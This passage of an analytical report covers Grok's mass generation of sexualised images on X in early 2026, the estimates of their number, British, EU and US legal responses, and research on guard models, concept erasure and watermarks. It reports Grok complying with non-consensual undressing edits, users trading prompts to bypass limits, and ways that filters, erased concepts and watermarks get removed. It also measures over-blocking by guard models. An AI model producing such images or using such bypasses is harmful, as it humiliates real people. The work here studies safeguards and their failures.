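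X first limited image generation to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and on 9 January according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. This greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X announced that nobody could use the account to edit real people into revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Google had been stricter in 2024, when it suspended all images of people after a backlash over Gemini's historical pictures.

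### The estimate of three million images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these counts. The CCDH then applied the proportions to everything Grok had posted in that period, about 4.6 million images (4.62 million before further rounding):

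- All sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million
- Sexualised images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The margin of error from sampling, at the usual 95% level, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × N

where p is the proportion in the sample, n is the sample size and N is the total number of images. For all sexualised images the margin is about 31,000, or 1% of the estimate. For children it is about 4,500, or 19%, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The CCDH's published figure of 23,338 looks precise, but it rests on 101 images, each of which represents about 231 others.

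Classification error is a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error. The CCDH used an AI tool to help classify the images, and a larger sample would not remove any systematic mistakes. If the tool recognised every sexualised image but also wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, the true total would be about 85,000 lower than the estimate, a difference nearly three times the sampling margin. The estimate for children is far more sensitive. If the tool wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images, about 20 of the 101 cases in the sample would be false, unless people checked each one. Missed cases would make the estimate too low, and even a careful reviewer can judge age only by appearance.

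The total depends more on the definition than on either kind of error. According to Engadget, the CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, and any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably count, as would a picture of an invented person in swimwear on a beach. There is good reason for a broad definition, because a stranger who makes an image of a woman in a bikini without her consent can humiliate her even if it shows no nudity, but the definition also includes images that harm nobody.

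The CCDH did not examine the prompts, so it couldn't distinguish edits of real photographs from pictures that users had generated from text alone. It also had no data on whether the people in the photographs had agreed to the edits. Some later accounts overstate what it found. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, describes all three million images as non-consensual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This presents the middle of a range as a minimum and treats every image in the CCDH's category as abuse material. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, wrote more cautiously that such images "may amount to" abuse material.

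### Other counts of the same images

For a separate estimate in The New York Times, Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. They used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the posts probably contained sexualised images of women, which comes to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days.

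For a third count, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from the start of the surge, 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
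| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |

Most of the difference between the first two estimates, 3.0 and 1.8 million, comes from the CCDH counting men and children as well as women. According to The Independent, almost two million of the CCDH's three million images showed women. That is about 43% of everything Grok posted in the period, close to the 41% that the Times found.

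This agreement is useful because the CCDH campaigns on the subject and Musk sued it in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the lawsuit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both relied on software to recognise sexual content and could share some of its mistakes. Still, the true number of sexualised images of women is unlikely to have been much below a million.

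The hourly rates differ more. An analysis reported by Bloomberg found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one day in late December, while the CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,400 an hour over 11 days. Growth in early January or a narrower definition in the first analysis could explain the difference.

### Why a benchmark would have missed much of this

The misuse of Grok depended heavily on distribution. Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, told the Times that nudifying tools had existed before, but never with the same reach, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the Times's estimate, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than an edited photograph.

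Of the three quantities that determine expected harm, the number of attempts rose sharply, and public posting increased the damage each success could do. Capability played some part, because Grok had to be able to edit a photograph convincingly. But a 14-fold rise in nine days is too sudden to come from gradual model improvement, and the number of images fell once X restricted who could make them. Bommasani and colleagues' forecast that personalised abuse would become easy to produce was correct in this case, though much of that ease came from how the company offered the feature.

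Grok's defaults would also have been hard to judge from an ordinary safety test. A benchmark that asked for nude pictures would have recorded many refusals, but it might not have included requests for swimwear, which look harmless if the person in the photograph is a consenting adult or doesn't exist. It also would not have tested what happens to an image after it is generated. Of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample, 29% were still accessible on X on 15 January, and even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

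Records from real use can also identify victims. On 5 January, one woman whose photograph Grok had altered replied demanding that the image be deleted, saying she had not given permission. European politicians are frequent targets of sexual deepfakes, though most of the available counts are not specific to Grok. Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page from a group in the European Parliament, cites research that found such images of 147 politicians, 138 of them women. In October, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of its members, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). An audit with invented faces can measure whether a generator treats women differently, but it cannot show that abusers target women far more often than men.

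The same records leave out the requests that Grok refused. The Times's 1.8 million images could have come from 2 million requests, of which Grok refused 10%, or from 18 million requests, of which it refused 90%. Those refusal rates would get very different scores in a laboratory test, though the number of harmful images is the same. The counts therefore can't show whether Grok refused less often than other companies' generators.

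The CCDH and Times counts don't show how many people Grok depicted, because one person may appear in hundreds of images. The 43,000 videos on Mr. Deepfakes showed about 3,800 people, an average of 11 videos per person, but neither the CCDH nor the Times published a comparable figure for Grok. Both counted only what Grok posted on X and left out sexual images that users made in the app or on the website, so the total for all versions of Grok must be higher.

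### Investigations in Britain and the European Union

At least two countries, Malaysia and Indonesia, announced temporary bans on Grok in January. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X assessed the risks before it changed its service, tried to prevent people in Britain from seeing illegal intimate images and child abuse material, and removed such material quickly (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

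Ofcom explained on 3 February that Britain's Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if they are pornographic, come from a web search or can reach other users. Ofcom could therefore investigate posts on X, including images made through Grok's account there, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. People who make images that Ofcom cannot investigate can still be prosecuted in some cases, because since 6 February it has been an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

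By 14 October, the case had reached the stage at which Ofcom decides whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had also found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X. X changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. The News International, citing Reuters, also reports that Grok still generated sexualised images in tests, even when users said the people shown had not consented. The article does not specify who ran the tests or when, so they are weak evidence of how Grok behaved in October.

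The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said these risks "seem to have materialised" (Law Society of Ireland, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026).

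The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. If that is correct, staffing contributed to the failure as much as the model did.

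The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened the case. This is not unusually slow, since an earlier case against X, opened in December 2023, took two years to decide. That case ended in a €120 million fine over deceptive design, advertising transparency and access to data, according to IT-Online.

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how European authorities treated Grok's images as possibly unlawful processing of personal data as well as harmful content. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is investigating whether X had a legal basis for processing people's data and built in enough protection. The British data regulator is investigating Grok's development and deployment. These inquiries can extend to decisions the company made before anyone posted an image.

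### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and related companies under state consumer protection laws. Their central allegation is that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users to a struggling product (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). Virginia alleges in its complaint that the companies built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity.

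AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia alleges Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model, told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. Virginia also alleges that most major developers had designed their products to prevent sexualised images, and that limiting Grok's feature to subscribers simply made the abuse profitable. According to the complaint, X's statements in January about its new restrictions were false or misleading because users could still make the images in the app and on the website.

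SpaceXSI replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It said it tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against those users' accounts and notifies the police. It has also filed at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of making such images.

The two sides disagree about whether users defeated Grok's safeguards or the safeguards were never adequate, and each could be right about different images. Virginia itself alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits, which fits the company's account of determined abusers. But the Washington Post reported that Grok complied with requests for revealing clothing, which supports the states, at least for that kind of image. No court has decided either case, and both complaints draw heavily on news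 reports, so they add limited independent evidence. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its law.

Vergnolle also mentions accusations that Grok's developer trained it on child sexual abuse material. Outsiders can't check this as they could with LAION's public datasets.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU amended its Artificial Intelligence Act to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, nobody may sell, put into service or use such a system in the EU. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

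The EU ban on nudification apps also affects general image generators. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images, for example a way to detect abuse.

But the ban may not cover much of what Grok produced. According to the Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), it covers images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts, or of sexually explicit acts, without that person's consent. The CCDH's three million images include people in swimwear and people who don't exist. An edit that puts a real woman in a bikini might fall outside the ban too, depending on how authorities interpret "intimate". The Commission has published draft guidelines on applying the rules and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

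Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the day the EU's ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation had checked them for Green members of the European Parliament. The sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. A visit doesn't necessarily produce an image, so these figures measure demand better than harm. One day is too short to judge a law, but the operators had known about the deadline, and only one site, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have closed.

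National authorities and the EU's AI Office share responsibility for enforcement. The week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

The Commission also sent questions to Google and Apple about nudification apps in their stores, and to Google Search and Meta about how people find such tools. Questioning these companies could matter more than pursuing each site, because a developer can open a new site more easily than replace an app store. But the stores have treated large and small companies differently. Engadget reported that Apple and Google left Grok available in January, although they had removed similar apps from other developers.

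## Trials of filters, concept removal and watermarks

The EU's ban on nudification requires developers of image generators to build in adequate technical safeguards. Researchers can test a safeguard by adding it to a model and repeating the same requests. Such trials have already shown that adversarial training makes encoders more resistant to adversarial inputs, that removing duplicates from training data reduces copying of training images, and that instructions to diversify people change who appears in the generated images.

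Safeguards against the misuse of image generators act at several stages. Filters check either the prompt before the model runs or the image it produces. Concept removal changes the model's weights so that it stops producing nudity, for example, or imitating a living artist's style. Watermarks and signed records help people find out where an image came from.

### How a guardrail applies a written policy

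Many filters are guard models, which are separate from the main model and inspect its inputs and outputs. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the guard's task as labeling a request, and the main model's response if there is one, as safe or unsafe. The guard also names the category of anything unsafe, using a list of prohibited categories it is given. Because the guard is separate, an operator can replace the guard without retraining the main model or risking its other abilities.

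LlavaGuard, a guard model for images, has nine fixed categories. An operator can switch one off but can't add a new one, which is a problem when the rules change. A vision-language model (VLM) is more flexible in principle, because the operator can write a policy in ordinary language and give it to the model along with each image.

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (March 2026), Piao, Yan and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether guard models follow such policies. They took unsafe images and had an image editor change only the offending part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. This produced 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures, which people labelled under five policies. The most permissive policy, L1, allows every image in the set. L2 permits sexual content but not extreme violence, while L3 and L4 are close to ordinary social norms. The strictest, L5, prohibits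 even a kiss, and 59% of the images break it.

Under L1 a guard should block nothing, so the share it blocks is its false-alarm rate. For the other policies, the benchmark uses

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of unsafe images the guard flags, FP the number of safe images it flags, and FN the number of unsafe images it misses. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Guard | False alarms, L1 | F1, L2 | F1, L4 | F1, L5 |
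|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general VLM) | 52.5% | 20.6 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 50.9% | 16.7 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 83.9% | 13.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 55.1% | 5.6 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| Llama Guard | 0% | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |

Most of the guards did best under L4, the policy closest to common sense, and blocked at least half of the images when the policy allowed everything. Llama Guard raised no false alarms under L1, but it also caught no violations under L2 or L5. None of the 11 models in the main comparison scored as high under L5 as a guard that flagged every image, which would score 2 × 59 ÷ (2 × 59 + 41), or about 74%.

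These error rates come from a deliberately hard test. Half of the images were originally unsafe, the other half are near-copies of them, and L1 contradicts what the models learned in training. The results are good evidence that guards apply what they learned about harm in training instead of the written policy, but they don't show how often a guard would block an ordinary holiday photograph.

Training a guard model on one policy can make it less adaptable. When Piao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on L1 with labelled examples, it classified every image as safe under all five policies. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on the benchmark that matches its training but 36.0 on general questions about images, compared with 56.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the researchers asked it how many cars were approaching in a street scene, it returned a safety assessment.

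The paper's own method uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct verdicts under the policy it is given. This made the model better at recognising harmful images but hardly better at following new rules. With the same training data as QwenGuard, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 41.7 to 62.4 on UnsafeBench, which tests harmful images under a single policy. On the five changing policies, the overall score fell from 48.7 to 45.6. A version trained on edited pairs reached 49.4, but with 62 pairs that gain is too small to mean much.

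*ProGuard* addresses harms that the policy's writers didn't foresee. During training, the researchers randomly deleted categories from the policy's list and rewarded the guard for detecting that an unsafe image fitted none of the remaining categories, and for naming the missing one. They report a 52.6% improvement in detecting such harms.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can still affect many people. Suppose a platform receives one million harmless images and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them:

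1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 wrongful blocks

Suppose users also upload 1,000 harmful images, and the filter catches 95% of them. It blocks 10,950 images in total, of which only 950, or about 9%, are harmful. The operator can raise the threshold for blocking to reduce false alarms, but the filter will miss more harmful images. Alternatively, people can review the blocked images, which in this example takes about 11.5 reviews for each harmful image.

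A filter that receives only the image can't distinguish a bikini picture that a woman posted herself from one that a stranger made from her passport photograph. A filter that also receives the request and the original photograph can detect that someone is asking to undress a real person, the kind of edit X's January restrictions on Grok were meant to stop, but it can't determine whether that person agreed.

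### Steering a generator away from a concept

Developers can also filter training data to try to keep a generator from learning unwanted content. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without most explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared it with version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Filtering the data roughly halved the number of images in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts, from 796 with version 1.4 to 417 with version 2.0.

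They proposed a much cheaper method that edits a finished model. It starts with two copies of the generator, one frozen and one that will change. The frozen copy predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the name of the unwanted concept as the prompt and once with no prompt. The changing copy then learns to predict the following whenever it receives the name:

target = prediction without the name − η × (prediction with the name − prediction without the name)

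The part in brackets is what the name adds to the prediction, and η sets how strongly to reverse it. Suppose η is 1 and the frozen copy predicts 0.5 for one value in the picture without a prompt and 0.7 with "Van Gogh". The target is then 0.5 − (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.3. The name now moves the picture away from Van Gogh's style by as much as it used to move it closer. Classifier-free guidance, which makes generators follow prompts more closely, exaggerates the same difference in the opposite direction. The method needs the concept's name and 1,000 training steps, but no new images.

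The effect of removing a concept depends on which of the model's weights are changed. Changing only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, removes an artist's style mainly when the prompt names the artist. Changing the other weights removes a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend this second method for nudity, which often appears without being requested. However, when used to remove one artist's style, it also altered the styles of other artists.

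They wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later tests have not supported this.

### What removal leaves behind and what it damages

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) removed everyday objects from Stable Diffusion with six methods, including the 2023 method ESD. They generated four images for each of 5,056 prompts, such as "small red metallic chair", and had other models check whether the object appeared. The table gives the results for version 1.4 with Qwen2.5-VL as the checker. Three other checkers gave similar figures.

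| Removal method | Removed concept still appears | Other concepts appear when requested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| RECE | 23.6% | 59.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25.1% | 56.8% |
| MACE | 27.2% | 57.9% |
| UCE | 28.7% | 67.5% |
| ESD | 33.7% | 55.6% |
| SPM | 35.2% | 55.1% |

Every method greatly reduced the unwanted concept, but none removed it completely, and all of them damaged the rest of the model. More thorough removal did not always do more damage. RECE removed more of the unwanted concept and preserved more of everything else than four of the other five methods did. UCE left slightly more of the unwanted concept than RECE but preserved the most of everything else. The damage was greatest for concepts close to the removed one. For example, removing "red car" affected pictures of red buses.

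The damage matters because most requests have nothing to do with the removed concept. If one in 1,000 requests to a service is for that concept, then out of a million requests, UCE would prevent about 630 unwanted images but make about 247,000 other requests fail that used to work. A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly block about 10,000. The UCE figure probably overstates the damage in ordinary use, since many real requests are less like the removed concept than the benchmark's household objects, animals and vehicles are. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also an old model, and a current generator might be damaged less.

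*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) found similar faults in a wider comparison of five concept-removal methods on 206 concepts, including celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and brand logos. Most methods did noticeably worse when a prompt described the concept without naming it, which suggests that they had weakened the model's link between the name and the image more than its ability to generate the image. Some of the edited models also generated men and White people more often than the original did. Generating an image took two to eight times as long.

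Most of the edited models still matched or beat the original on FID, a measure of image quality that can stay the same when a model generates a good picture of the wrong thing. A developer who checked only FID would miss most of the damage Saha and colleagues found.

Some developers try to repair the damage from concept removal by retraining the edited model on a selection of other concepts. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) reports that such repairs recover only part of what was lost and fail for concepts outside the selection. A test that uses the same selection would therefore overstate the repair's success.

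Researchers have also recovered removed concepts, and a concept can return by accident when someone trains the model further on unrelated images. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) tested eight combinations of removal method and concept. Removal failed from the start in one, the concept returned during later training in three, and it stayed removed in four.

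The paper proposes a hardening step that takes about six minutes. It trains the edited model a little more while blocking changes along the directions that the model uses for visually similar concepts. In one test without hardening, a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in up to 71.4% of images after later training. Hardening reduced this to 28.6%, which the paper calls complete protection because it counts a concept as having returned only at 30% or more. When the concept was an object rather than a style, hardening delayed its return but did not prevent it. The later training in these tests was not a deliberate attempt to recover the concept, which would probably be harder to resist.

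### Invisible watermarks and signed records

Provenance tools help people find out later how an image was made, but they don't stop anyone from making one. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark that Google adds to all its AI-generated images. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

SynthID uses two networks. An encoder makes small changes across the finished picture, and a decoder looks for them. Google trains the two together to minimise

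average of [ loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked) ], with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random edit, such as cropping or compression. The first loss is high when the decoder misses a mark, and the second is high when it reports a mark that isn't there. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and marked images below a limit ε. A stronger mark is easier to detect after editing but also easier to see. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use the same watermark for all its generators.

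Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, including rotations, filters, added text and noise. They set the decoder's threshold so that it wrongly detected a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked images.

| Watermark | Detected after edits of random strength | Detected after the harshest edits |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% |
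| WAM (Meta) | 90.62% | 83.37% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | about 88.8% | about 76.8% |
| StegaStamp | about 72.5% | about 66.7% |

SynthID-O's detection rate was 98.06% even when the harshest edits were combined. Google DeepMind ran these tests on its own product, but the lead over other methods is large. False positives matter more at Google's scale than in a laboratory. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a search engine that checked a billion ordinary photographs would wrongly label a million of them as AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues suggest letting the decoder abstain in doubtful cases.

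The detection rates apply to ordinary editing, not to deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks require substantial resources. They also try to prevent forgery, in which someone adds a mark to a real photograph to make it look AI-generated. One defence is to store an embedding of every generated image and trust a mark only if the image also matches a stored embedding.

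Under C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file that states how it made or edited the image. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the record or the image has changed since. The record can hold far more detail than SynthID-O's 136 bits, but it is metadata, separate from the picture, so software often strips it by accident and anyone can delete it on purpose. A watermark usually survives the loss of metadata, so Gowal and colleagues recommend using both.

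### Why a missing mark doesn't make an image authentic

A checker may find no mark on an AI-generated image because the generator never added one, someone removed the mark or record, or the checker looked for a different company's watermark. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images are AI-generated and that 180 of those carry a detectable mark. If the decoder finds all 180 and makes no false reports, 120 of the remaining 820 images, or about 15%, are AI-generated. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that an image is AI-generated from 30% to about 15%. If only a tenth of the generated images carried marks, the chance would fall only to about 28%.

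The presence of a mark can also mislead. If someone uses a generator to remove a lamp-post from a real photograph, the result may be marked even though the event it shows did happen. A valid C2PA signature identifies who signed the record, but the scene may still have been staged.

Provenance information also does little for victims when viewers already know an image is AI-generated. Everyone who saw Grok's edits on X could see that Grok had made them, but the women in the pictures were humiliated anyway. A watermark works best against deception, though it can also help investigators trace an image to a service, and perhaps to an account if the company keeps records.

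### Hosted and open-weight generators

A company that hosts its generator can filter every request, mark every image before the user receives it, keep the weights private, and change a rule within hours. Hosting doesn't guarantee that the company will do any of this. Grok was hosted, and so was Pika, the video generator with the highest harmful generation rate in VMDT.

When a model's weights are public, each safeguard depends on the user's cooperation. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but Gandikota and colleagues noted that users could easily disable it because the code and weights were public. Users can also skip a watermark if a separate program adds it after the image is generated. Gowal and colleagues warn that publishing the watermarking models makes marks particularly easy to remove and could help people attack related private models. Concept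 removal lasts longer than a filter because it changes the weights, but later training can undo it. The developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

Filtering the training data is probably the hardest safeguard to undo after release, because a user would have to teach the model the missing content rather than restore something that was disabled. But Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, still produced about half as many explicit images as version 1.4, and people can fine-tune an open model on their own images.

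Despite these drawbacks, open weights make much of the research on safeguards possible. Saha's and Aladawi's teams found faults in concept removal because they could edit Stable Diffusion and test it thousands of times. Kowalczuk and colleagues' privacy attacks on autoregressive generators also relied on released models. Outside researchers can test a hosted generator only by submitting prompts and examining the images it returns, and the company can change the generator between tests or close their accounts.

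Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the harms depends on what the release adds. Researchers still learn a great deal from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and withdrawing it now would protect hardly anyone, since better open generators are available. Openly releasing a new model that edits photographs of strangers much more convincingly than any existing open model would give abusers a new ability, and the developer could not recall the weights. The developer could instead host the model and give independent researchers access to the weights under contract. That would preserve some of the research, though the developer would choose who examines its work.
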